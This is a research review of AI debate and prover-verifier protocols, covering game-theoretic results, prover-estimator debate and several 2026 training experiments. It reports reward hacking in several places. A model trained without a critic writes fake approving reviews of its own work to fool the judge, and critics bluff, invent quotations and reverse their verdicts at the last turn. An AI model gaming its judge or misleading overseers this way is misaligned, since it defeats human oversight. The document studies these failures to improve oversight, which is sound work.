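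However, the biased adviser in Calvano and colleagues' study still wants the listener to end up fairly close to the truth, while a debater defending a wrong answer shares no interest with the judge. The study also has one adviser instead of two opponents, and its listener knows the adviser's habits exactly. A debate judge has to infer the debaters' habits from labelled examples, so a small accidental pattern could be lost in the noise before the judge learns to use it.

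### Who moves first

Whether learning players reach a useful equilibrium also depends on which of them adapts to the other. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) analyzes this for a game in which one prover and a verifier both learn. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover always argues for yes. Their incentives agree when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no, much like those of one debater and a learning judge.

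In a *Stackelberg* game, the leader commits to a strategy first, anticipating the follower's best response. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions, which differ in who leads and in when the players see the question. They assumed that a reliable proof system exists, meaning one in which the prover can convince the verifier that the answer is yes if and only if it is, and asked which equilibria give such a system.

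| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier leads, before seeing the question | Every equilibrium is reliable |
| Both choose at once, before seeing the question | A reliable equilibrium exists, but so does one where the verifier ignores the prover |
| The prover leads, and both choose before seeing the question | The prover hides all information |
| The verifier chooses after seeing the question | The verifier can settle on the right answer without learning to check proofs |

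A verifier that chooses its strategy first can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best response is to supply one whenever it can, so the verifier makes no errors, and any less reliable rule would make it less accurate. If the two choose at the same time, neither can start using a proof system alone. While the verifier ignores proofs, the prover gains nothing by offering them, and while the messages contain no proofs, the verifier has nothing to gain by reading them.

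The result for a leading prover depends on how its reward is calculated. In a simple example, the answer is a bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the prover can send either the true bit or a blank. Anil and colleagues score the prover by the logarithm of the probability the verifier assigns to yes. If the verifier's probabilities range from 1% to 99%, a prover that always sends the true bit has an average loss of 2.31, because the penalty is severe whenever the answer is no. Always sending a blank gives a loss of 0.69, so the prover does better by hiding the answer.

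If the prover's reward were the probability itself, as with the vote shares in the runs by Kenton and colleagues, both habits would earn 0.5 on average from a calibrated verifier. The prover would then have no reason to either hide or reveal the truth.

### Learning speed and anticipation

Players that learn by gradient descent have no formal leader or follower, but their relative speed can create similar roles. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied a decision-maker and the people who try to game its decisions, such as a spam filter's owner and spammers. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers adapt to it, so the filter leads. If it retrains every few hours and the spammers change tactics once a week, the spammers in effect lead, because their success depends on how the filter reacts.

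Both sides can do better when the model follows, meaning that it adjusts to people's behavior after they act. In one example, people try to raise their score from a linear model by shifting their data by up to a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 2, in units where the true effect has size 1. When the model leads, people shift their data by the full 2, which adds 0.40 to the model's loss and gives them a gain of 0.40. When people lead, they shift it by only 1, because a larger shift would make the model rely on the data less. The model's added loss falls to 0.25 and people's gain rises to 0.50. Debaters that anticipated the judge's reaction might pad their arguments less for the same reason.

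This seems to clash with Anil and colleagues' warning that a leading prover may hide everything, since a fast judge would make the debaters the leaders. But they also prove that gradient descent reaches the reliable outcome in the bit example, assuming the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

The prover in this version can send the true bit or a blank, but never a false bit. Suppose it starts by sending a blank half the time, whatever the answer. The verifier quickly learns that a 1 means yes, a 0 means no, and a blank is equally likely to mean either. The prover therefore sends more 1s when the answer is yes and more blanks when it is no. Once it reveals 80% of the yes answers but only 20% of the no answers, a blank means yes only 20% of the time. Eventually, the prover sends a 1 whenever the answer is yes, and the verifier treats a blank as a no. In a debate with verified quotations,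 a judge might likewise learn to give less credence to a debater that produces none.

These results don't conflict, because the slow players are scored differently. In the work of Zrnic and colleagues, they are scored after the fast side has adapted, so they learn to anticipate its reaction. The prover in the bit example is scored by the current verifier and treats it as fixed. When Anil and colleagues instead included the verifier's reaction in the prover's gradient, the prover ended up sending only blanks.

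Ordinary policy gradient training resembles the case where debaters don't anticipate how the judge will learn, because the current judge scores each argument before training on it. A judge that learns quickly therefore shouldn't turn the debaters into leaders by itself. Debaters could still come to anticipate the judge's learning if, for example, developers repeatedly kept whichever debater did best against a retrained judge.

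### Training a prover and verifier together

Anil and colleagues tested their theory with small neural networks. For the bit task, they gave the prover 16 possible messages and updated the verifier five times for every prover update. The verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations. They then froze it and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. Neither attack worked, but a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover failed completely under the same attacks.

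In a harder task, the verifier had to determine the color of a small plus sign hidden in an image, but could look at only part of the image at a time. The prover learned to send the sign's location. When the sign had the wrong color, the prover instead sent the location of the most misleading patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. The frozen verifier again resisted a prover that was trained further, and 99% of its yes verdicts were right when the messages were optimized directly. But Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

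Some of their training choices helped avoid the uninformative equilibrium. Extra verifier updates kept the verifier from ignoring the prover early on. Training the prover on the task beforehand gave its first messages some connection to the answer, although too much of this training made the results worse. They also gave the prover more updates once the verifier's accuracy had stayed high for a while. A debate developer could similarly check that the first arguments help the judge before starting joint training.

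Kirchner and colleagues took inspiration for their alternating rounds from the version where the verifier leads. Their verifier leads in each round but learns only from past provers, whereas a true leader would also account for the best response to its new strategy. Hammond and Adam-Day note the further difficulty that the verifier has to perform well against the worst possible prover, not just those it has encountered in training.

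### Learning from a judge that is sometimes wrong

The results so far are mostly about what the debaters converge to. Lechner and colleagues study how many wrong answers the debaters give while they learn what convinces the judge. In their model, the judge's rule is fixed but unknown to the debaters, who know only a set of possible rules. Under each of these rules, a proposer with the right answer has a way to win.

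In each round, the proposer answers a question, the debaters exchange arguments and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer. A round counts as a mistake if the proposer's answer was wrong, whatever the verdict.

Lechner and colleagues show that the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The proposer's regret is the number of rounds it loses, since it could have won them all if it had known the judge's rule. The critic's regret includes only the losses it could have avoided, because no critic can beat a correct answer backed by an irrefutable argument. If both regrets stay small, the proposer must soon give correct answers.

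But the regrets may not stay small. In the example where opposed debaters can be wrong half the time and cooperating ones at most once, most questions have the answer 0, and the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the critic can't refute. Each question is new, so earlier guesses don't help, and the proposer can't guarantee losing fewer than half the rounds. The exception is one special question, which the judge answers correctly regardless of the arguments. Even if this question kept coming up, a proposer that guessed at random each time would still have the best possible worst-case regret.

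The paper presents this as a case where opposed debaters can't learn, but the proof supports only the narrower conclusion that minimizing worst-case regret doesn't guarantee learning. A sensible proposer would remember the verdict on the special question, even with an opponent. Cooperation is also hard to arrange, because here it means that both debaters want the right answer itself. Without labels, developers can't reward right answers directly and can reward only the judge's approval.

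The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying for practical training. Let *d* be the largest number of mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can be forced to make when the judge always follows its rule. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then on some problems any debaters can be forced to make on the order of *dk* mistakes. For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues give a method that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes in expectation, so the *dk* bound is correct up to a constant factor.

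To see where the product comes from, suppose there are 40 possible arguments. If the answer is yes, exactly one of them convinces the judge, and if it is no, none does. Two debaters can test two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all, and they can limit themselves to 10 mistakes. Now suppose up to five verdicts are wrong. One failure no longer rules out an argument, because the judge may have rejected it wrongly. The debaters have to try each argument six times, which takes 120 rounds, and they can keep giving wrong answers throughout.

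Wrong verdicts can also prevent debaters from learning the correct answer. In another example, the same answer is correct for every question, and debaters who choose their arguments at random get a correct verdict 75% of the time. If they follow the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. But if a third of the verdicts are replaced with the wrong answer, only half of all verdicts are correct (two thirds of 75%). The debaters then learn nothing and are wrong half the time.

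In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers with some errors, its error rate can eventually fall to the feedback's error rate. This is not guaranteed in debate. If 2% of verdicts are wrong and *d* is 50, then *dk* equals the number of rounds, so the bound gives no guarantee.

These are worst-case results. They assume that an adversary chooses the judge's errors, that verdicts are yes or no, and that debaters carry over no general skills from earlier training. Real debaters begin as capable language models, and many of a judge's errors may be random enough to average out. However, errors that debaters have learned to exploit are not random, so a long training run may be closer to the worst case.

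The theory also leaves out the judge's learning. If the judge's rule changes during training, earlier verdicts may be wrong under the new rule, and *k* can keep growing as long as the judge keeps changing. But a judge that learns from labels should make fewer errors later, which would lower *k*. Lechner and colleagues' model can't show which effect is larger, because its judge has one correct rule throughout and no labels to learn from.

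## Prover–estimator debate: the theory and a first test

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, an honest debater can lose because it can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument. Beth Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after running into it in debates between people.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the ten claims is false. But finding the factor is so hard that some encryption systems rely on that difficulty, and Bob can only guess which claim to challenge. He guesses right one time in ten, and then Alice splits that range into ten more. After five rounds of splitting, he will have picked the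 range containing the factor every time in only one debate out of 100,000.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which Bob only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, without finding the flaw. Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't reliably do if neither of them knows where the flaw is.

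### One debate in numbers

Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right. She splits that subclaim, and the process repeats. After a fixed number of splits, *d*, a human judge rules on the last subclaim.

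Alice and Bob are both models in training. The judge is frozen, and the theory assumes that it rules correctly on these final subclaims. Bob is a debater playing a zero-sum game against Alice, although his probabilities make him look like a judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have revised the scoring since they first published it. In the revised rules, Alice's average reward has three parts:

- At the start, she earns *r*^(d+1) times the probability that Bob gives to her answer.
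- After each split, she earns *r*^k · *s* · (*P* − *p*).
- When the judge rules, she earns *s* · (*v* − *p*).

*p* is Bob's existing estimate for the claim under discussion, and *P* is the probability that follows from his new estimates for its subclaims. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice called *p* too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The verdict *v* is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. *k* counts down from *d* to 1, and *r* is 1/ρ, where developers set ρ according to how fragile an argument they will allow. If ρ is 2, the stakes double every round.

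For example, Alice says that a drug works because at least two of its three trials are sound. All three are sound. Here ρ is 2 and there is a single split. Bob gives her answer a 40% chance, so she starts with ¼ × 0.4 = 0.10, and she calls his estimate too low. He then gives each trial an 80% chance of being sound, independently of the others. That makes it 90% likely that at least two are sound, which contradicts his earlier 40%, so Alice earns ½ × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.25. She picks the first trial and again calls his estimate too low. The judge finds the trial sound, so she earns another 1 − 0.8 = 0.20.

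| Bob's estimate for the drug | Bob's estimate for each trial | Start | After the split | Judge's ruling | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth from the start. If he doubts a true claim, he can either back down later and be penalized for the inconsistency, or keep doubting it until the judge rules, when he has the most to lose.

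### What the theory guarantees

Bob might still try to hide a big lie about the main claim behind small lies about the subclaims. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged. In the drug example, two trials have to be misjudged to overturn the conclusion. If each trial has a 10% chance of being misjudged, the chance of two errors is at most 15%, even if the errors tend to occur together. The argument is therefore 1.5-stable, which is within the limit of 2.

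The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With six studies, four are favorable, and losing any one of those leaves no majority. Bob could say that exactly one of the four is wrong, with each equally likely. His estimate for each would be off by only 25%, but the majority would certainly be gone, so this argument is only 4-stable.

The guarantee has two halves. The first is that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her average payoff for telling the truth is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however capable Bob is. Stability allows an error in Bob's subclaims to grow at most ρ-fold in the conclusion, and the stakes also grow ρ-fold each round. He therefore can't gain more by shrinking his error gradually than he loses in later rounds. If his first estimate is off by *e*, lying reduces his total payoff by at least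 (*r*^d − *r*^(d+1))*e*. In the table's second row, *e* is 0.6 and the reduction is exactly that minimum, 0.15.

The other half limits what Alice can earn by being wrong. For any strategy of hers, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of her answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Bob can do this without knowing where the flaws are. When Alice claims that the composite number is prime, he gives her answer a 0% chance. He then says that exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely, so he gives each of her claims a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent, and she earns nothing from the split. If she picks a range at random and calls 90% too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she earns nothing, and she could only do better if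 she knew something about where the factor was.

Together, the two halves imply that Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium, or over 95% if ε is 1%. This result requires that Alice can answer her subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, and that her arguments are stable on all but the same fraction. With ε still at 1%, ρ at 2 and five splits, each condition may fail on at most one question in 6,400.

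### How an unstable argument breaks it

Now suppose the number is prime, and Alice supports this with the same ten ranges. All ten claims are true, but a single false one would make the conclusion false, so the argument is only 10-stable. If ρ is still 2, Bob can lie successfully. He again gives her answer a 0% chance and each range 90%. Alice earns nothing at the start or after the split. The judge then confirms that the range she picked has no factor, and she earns 0.1. An honest Bob would have lost 0.25. Against the lying Bob, Alice would do better to agree that the number isn't prime, which would earn her 0.25 at the start.

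Raising ρ to 10 restores the guarantee, since Bob still loses 0.1 by lying and now loses only 0.01 by being honest. But the reward for a right answer also shrinks to 0.01, and each further split divides it by ten. After five splits it is one millionth, compared with 1/64 if ρ could be kept at 2. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. Splitting the argument into halves doesn't avoid this growth. A claim that depends on two halves is 2-stable, but a proof with a thousand steps takes ten halvings, which multiplies the number of debates by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

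Bob's estimates are the same whether the number is prime or not, so they don't distinguish an honest proof from an obfuscated one. Barnes made a related objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) own summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She had always seen the problem as telling these two kinds of argument apart, because one can avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, and stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate from step to step, such as a proof.

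Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They need stability only to show that honest arguments win, not that dishonest ones lose, so a developer who is wrong about stability gets a less useful system but not a less safe one. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to proof-checking software and using the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an October 2026 paper that proposes a different protocol, likewise describes prover–estimator debate as a solution for problems that can be broken into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

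If each claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote over them makes the argument stable. With eleven pieces, each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about six times in a million. But if all eleven rest on the same source, they are wrong together, and the majority is wrong 5% of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, points out that checking the pieces one by one wouldn't reveal this. By the post's formula, if the errors have a correlation of just 0.01, any amount of evidence is no more reliable than 100 independent pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol can't check independence, and that safety also depends on independence once developers use voting to obtain stability.

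### What the players have to be able to find

In the theory's Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice leads and Bob finds a nearly optimal response. Anil and colleagues warned that a leading prover may hide all its information, but their prover always had to argue for yes, whereas Alice chooses her answer. Against a Bob who responds well, she earns more reward when that answer is right.

The proof shows that a good response exists but gives no practical way to find it. It builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly looking for a way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, then correcting those estimates. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to address. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure. Training would have to reach a similar strategy from rewards alone.

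Bob's strategy may also require a lot of computation. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might need far less, but the theory guarantees "comparable" computation only when each split is small.

Bob also needs access to what Alice knows. In the proof, he can consult Alice's strategy as often as he likes. Irving wrote in the comments that in practice the two should be the same model or similar ones, and Bob should see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is much stronger, she may know where a flaw is when Bob doesn't, and can then beat his estimates.

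Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. They also suggest using Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked, since an honest Alice should earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This test depends on how well Bob has been trained, because a high reward could also mean that Alice is lying and Bob hasn't learned to respond.

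The judge also has to be right. One commenter asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue, so she could steer the debate toward one the judge gets wrong. Irving agreed that systematic human bias is a big issue for the method. The proofs also treat the judge's rulings as fixed, so they don't cover a judge that learns during training.

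### Guan and Hou's experiment

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models under these rules. Guan and Hou had the models debate whether a given answer was correct, using questions from QuALITY, a reading test that Anthropic also used in its 2023 run. The prover and estimator both started from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 but had separate weights. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

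The test replaced the human judge with two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checking each final claim several times and taking the majority view. This judge, called the oracle, stayed frozen. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim in each. The estimator, Bob, learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, following the advice to update Bob more often.

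Their rewards differ from the theory's in an important way. The estimator did not play against the prover for reward. It learned by supervised training to match the oracle's labels, with a loss for each subclaim of

(y − p)²

where *y* is 1 if the oracle finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and *p* is the estimator's probability. This makes it more like a judge learning from labels than like Bob, and the game is no longer zero-sum. It also needs labels for subclaims throughout the debate, whereas the original protocol needs a ruling only on the last one. The prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty. Guan and Hou say that its reward encouraged it to expose the estimator's errors and to reach correct answers, but they don't give a formula.

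Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its output probabilities barely changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave almost everything a probability near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

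### What the result counts against

The results don't show the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or collapse into uninformative play. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator would have changed its behavior and earned more reward, and this one did neither. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Uninformative play describes the debates better, but the models seem to have played that way from the start.

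The experiment doesn't contradict the theory either, because it didn't meet the conditions for honest arguments to win. The prover couldn't produce coherent subclaims, let alone stable ones, and small models may not have been able to answer them. Under the original scoring, a prover that can't make an honest case should earn very little reward against a good estimator. The estimator here wasn't good either, so the experiment never reached the situation the theorems describe. Guan and Hou say their results should not be read as a refutation of the protocol.

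They argue that the failure is "structural" and not a matter of scale or implementation, but this is hard to reconcile with the details of the run. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so it had at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the KL penalty further limited how much it could change. Twenty small updates might leave any model almost unchanged, whatever the rules of the debate.

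Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a single model rewarded for correct answers and a conventional debate with a challenger in place of the estimator, but they report results for neither. If the single model had also failed to learn with the same data and number of updates, the training setup would be to blame, whereas if it had learned well, the debate rules would be a more likely cause. They compare the trained models only with untrained versions of the same models, and some of the untrained models' apparently perfect scores came from cases where the estimator had failed to state a valid probability.

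Model size remains a plausible cause. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters didn't help, but the largest run took four days for 120 iterations, and 8 billion parameters is still small for questions about passages thousands of words long. The estimator's result is the most relevant to the protocol. Even with direct labels, it didn't learn to give good probabilities for subclaims in free-form language, which is the one skill the protocol requires of Bob. This result is uncertain, because the labels were noisy and many subclaims were incoherent. Guan and Hou also don't report what share of the subclaims were true, so 60% accuracy might be no better than always giving the more common answer.

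Low error on labelled subclaims wouldn't be enough for the theory either. Suppose 60% of subclaims are true and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a 60% probability. His estimates are perfectly calibrated, but if Alice, the prover, knows which subclaims are true, she can correctly predict whether each estimate is too low or too high. The theory needs Bob's estimates to be good enough that Alice can't use anything she knows to predict the direction of their errors. Training Bob against Alice rewards this directly, whereas Guan and Hou's loss doesn't.

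They also didn't test obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Their debates were shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. They propose first checking that the oracle gives consistent labels, measuring whether an untrained prover can write coherent subclaims, and training the estimator on a cleaned-up set of subclaims before training the prover. They would then train the two together and add arguments with hidden flaws. As of October 2026, no such follow-up appears to have been published.

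## How one debater comes to dominate, and what restores the balance

Even without cycling or equilibrium drift, a debate run can fail because one debater learns to win almost every time, however good its opponent's arguments are. The opponent then has little to learn from. This happened in 2026 in runs with a frozen judge, so a learning judge can't be the cause. All the training runs below used a frozen judge, and one of the studies trained no models.

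### Better answers from a judge that got worse

The 2026 run on competition mathematics used a Qwen model as both debaters and a smaller Llama model as the judge. It compared four ways of rewarding the proposer. With *verified rewards*, the proposer was rewarded whenever its answer matched the known solution, which gives a rough estimate of how much the model could learn from a perfect judge. In *consultancy*, it was rewarded for convincing the judge with no critic present. The other two methods were debates. In the short debate, the critic replied to the proposal and the judge ruled. In the long one, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then made a closing statement.

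The proposer's accuracy on questions held back from training rose under all four methods. Both debate methods did better than consultancy and worse than verified rewards, as the experimenters had expected. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the four results were hard to tell apart, because that judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

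Meanwhile, in the long debate, the Llama judge's verdicts were correct much less often after about the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge was rejecting more and more correct answers. The same happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

The transcripts showed that the critic had come to dominate by learning to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete and inadequate as a proof. In the long debate, it also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and then declare it wrong in the closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

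It may seem odd that the answers kept improving under a judge that was getting worse. But the proposer learns from the differences between its own attempts, so a harsh judge can still teach it something. Suppose that half of its attempts are right:

| Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Correct verdicts | Proposer's average reward | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
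| 90% | 40% | 75% | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 5% | 58% | 0.125 | +0.075 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct answers, but a right answer still earns more than a wrong one, so training continues in the right direction with a signal less than a third as strong. In the last row, the critic beats right and wrong answers equally often, so the proposer learns nothing about mathematics.

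These results come from a single random seed. The experimenters also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and they ran no comparison with a frozen critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training. They think this is why the experimenters restricted its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reason within that limit, although this would apply to all four methods.

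### Why the critic has the advantage

The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer, so when the answer is right, it can earn reward only by bluffing. This problem gets worse as training succeeds. As the proposer goes from being right 50% of the time to 90%, the share of the critic's practice that rewards only bluffing also rises from 50% to 90%.

The speaking order also favors the critic. In a post about their experiment, Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic can adapt its attack after reading the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive whatever attack comes. The critic also spoke last in both Qwen debates.

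The experimenters behind the Qwen run suggested two remedies but had tested neither. The first is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time. The critic would no longer have the last word, but it would still see the solution before writing its first critique. The second is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. If the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has shown this, the critic could try to win that argument too. The experimenters were unsure whether such repairs would add up to a robust set of rules or only uncover subtler failures.

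Part of the problem may be what the judge has to decide. A complaint that a solution skips a step can be true even though the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer alone, but pointing out skipped steps was still one of the critic's two main strategies, and it persuaded the judge. Once the judge finds a gap in the reasoning, it can't rely on the answer that follows and has to work out the answer itself. That is much harder than checking one disputed line, and it removes some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

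### The Google DeepMind results

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Their judge solved about 66% of the problems when asked to answer them itself. The model they trained, a more capable one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it. They ran each kind of training several times, except for verified rewards:

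| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate with one critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verified rewards | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. That percentage depends heavily on the single run trained on the known answers. If that run's peak had been one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%.

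Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate reaches a higher peak than training without a critic, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats every attempt at a problem as independent, but attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because of its difficulty. In the extreme case where all eight attempts at each problem agreed, 8,000 attempts would contain no more information than 1,000, and the true margin of error would be almost three times the calculated one. The four debate runs were also not exact repeats. Three had different word limits for the critic and the fourth used a different prompt, but the team pooled them because they behaved similarly.

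A gain of two points is small, and the paper puts more emphasis on what happened after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but fell as training went on without a critic. A developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't know when to stop training, which makes a method that stays near its peak more useful than one with a slightly higher peak.

The model trained without a critic fooled the judge in a crude way, by filling its solutions with commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary opponent and approved of the answer. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. In one example, the model gave a wrong count for a puzzle about the order in which a secretary types letters, then wrote several imaginary reviews reporting no errors, and the real judge accepted the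 answer. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

These habits did not appear in the debate runs, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step. A proposer alone had come to dominate this judge, and adding one critic was enough to prevent that, but it was difficult to stop the critic from dominating instead.

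### Word limits and smaller steps

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. It had learned to exploit the judge's tendency to side with whoever wrote more. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This resembles the last row of the first table, where the proposer loses whatever it writes. In the Qwen run accuracy kept rising, perhaps because a 768-token limit on every text kept the critic from writing at great length.

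Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by capping the critic's explanation to the judge at 50, 100 or 150 words. The cap did not cover private reasoning, so the critic could still search for an error at any length.

A short explanation is often enough to expose a real error. In a debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. It calculated the value at the edge of the range it had derived. The critic replied that no three positive numbers could reach that edge, so the value was impossible. The judge checked this and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution had mishandled a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. A word limit presumably weakens a bluff that relies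 on raising many doubts more than it weakens a precise objection.

The three word limits gave similar training curves and peaks. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. No results are reported for limits between 150 words and no limit, so nobody knows how far the limit could safely be raised.

A critic limited to 100 words can't explain a subtle error that needs a page, even when it has found one, and a judge that is never shown such errors will reward solutions that contain them. The right limit probably depends on the task, because a flaw in a large program may need more explanation than a flaw in a contest problem. Kenton and colleagues call for less restrictive ways to achieve the balance.

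Two attempts to make the judge's job easier without a critic failed. In one, the proposer had to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. In the other, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem. The model learned to exploit the judge even sooner, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

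The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate used without a critic. This kept the two roles stable, but it complicates the comparison with training without a critic. By a rough estimate, 100 steps of debate training move the weights about as far as 25 steps without a critic, so debate might seem to resist hacking only because it trains more slowly. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show whether this is the case.

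The transcripts suggest that slower learning is not the whole explanation. Without a critic, most solutions contained fake approvals within the first third of training, while debaters had not picked up the habit even late in their run. If the runs were about equally long, the debaters had changed enough for the habit to begin to appear. Training without a critic at the lower learning rate would test this directly.

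### What a rebuttal adds

The rebuttal did not help DeepMind's normal judge, but it did help the weakened judge, which had little room to reason. The difference seems to come from how easily each judge falls for a bluff.

When the weakened judge heard only a critique, the critic mostly stopped discussing the mathematics. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could answer, the judge's short verdicts dealt with mathematical details again. In one of these debates, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained how the solution had used it, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

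The weakened judge with a rebuttal lost reliability about as quickly as the normal judge with a critique alone, although it started from a lower level. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. This fits how the proposer learns. It can still learn from a judge that only slightly favors right answers, though more slowly, if that preference lasts.

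Adding turns didn't protect the judge in the Qwen run, where the critic used its closing statement to reverse its own earlier verdict. In the DeepMind debates with a rebuttal, the proposer spoke both first and last. Having the last word may partly make up for the critic's chance to adapt, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

A rebuttal, or any other exchange between debaters, might not help a judge that is too weak to follow the argument at all. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability, though it did not train the debaters. The weakened DeepMind judge may have been above that level, since it was a capable model with little room to think.

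### How much a dishonest critic matters

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because a developer would keep only the proposer's opening solution after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who defends the client, guilty or not. On this view, an advantage for the critic can be useful, since it forces the proposer to write overwhelmingly convincing solutions.

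One test supports this up to a point. The proposer was prompted to give wrong answers and the critic to push the weakened judge toward the wrong verdict, and both were then trained as usual. The proposer learned to ignore its prompt, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them. Even so, the proposer's accuracy reached about the same peak as in debates with ordinary prompts. By the paper's own account, this was a mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest habit acquired in training.

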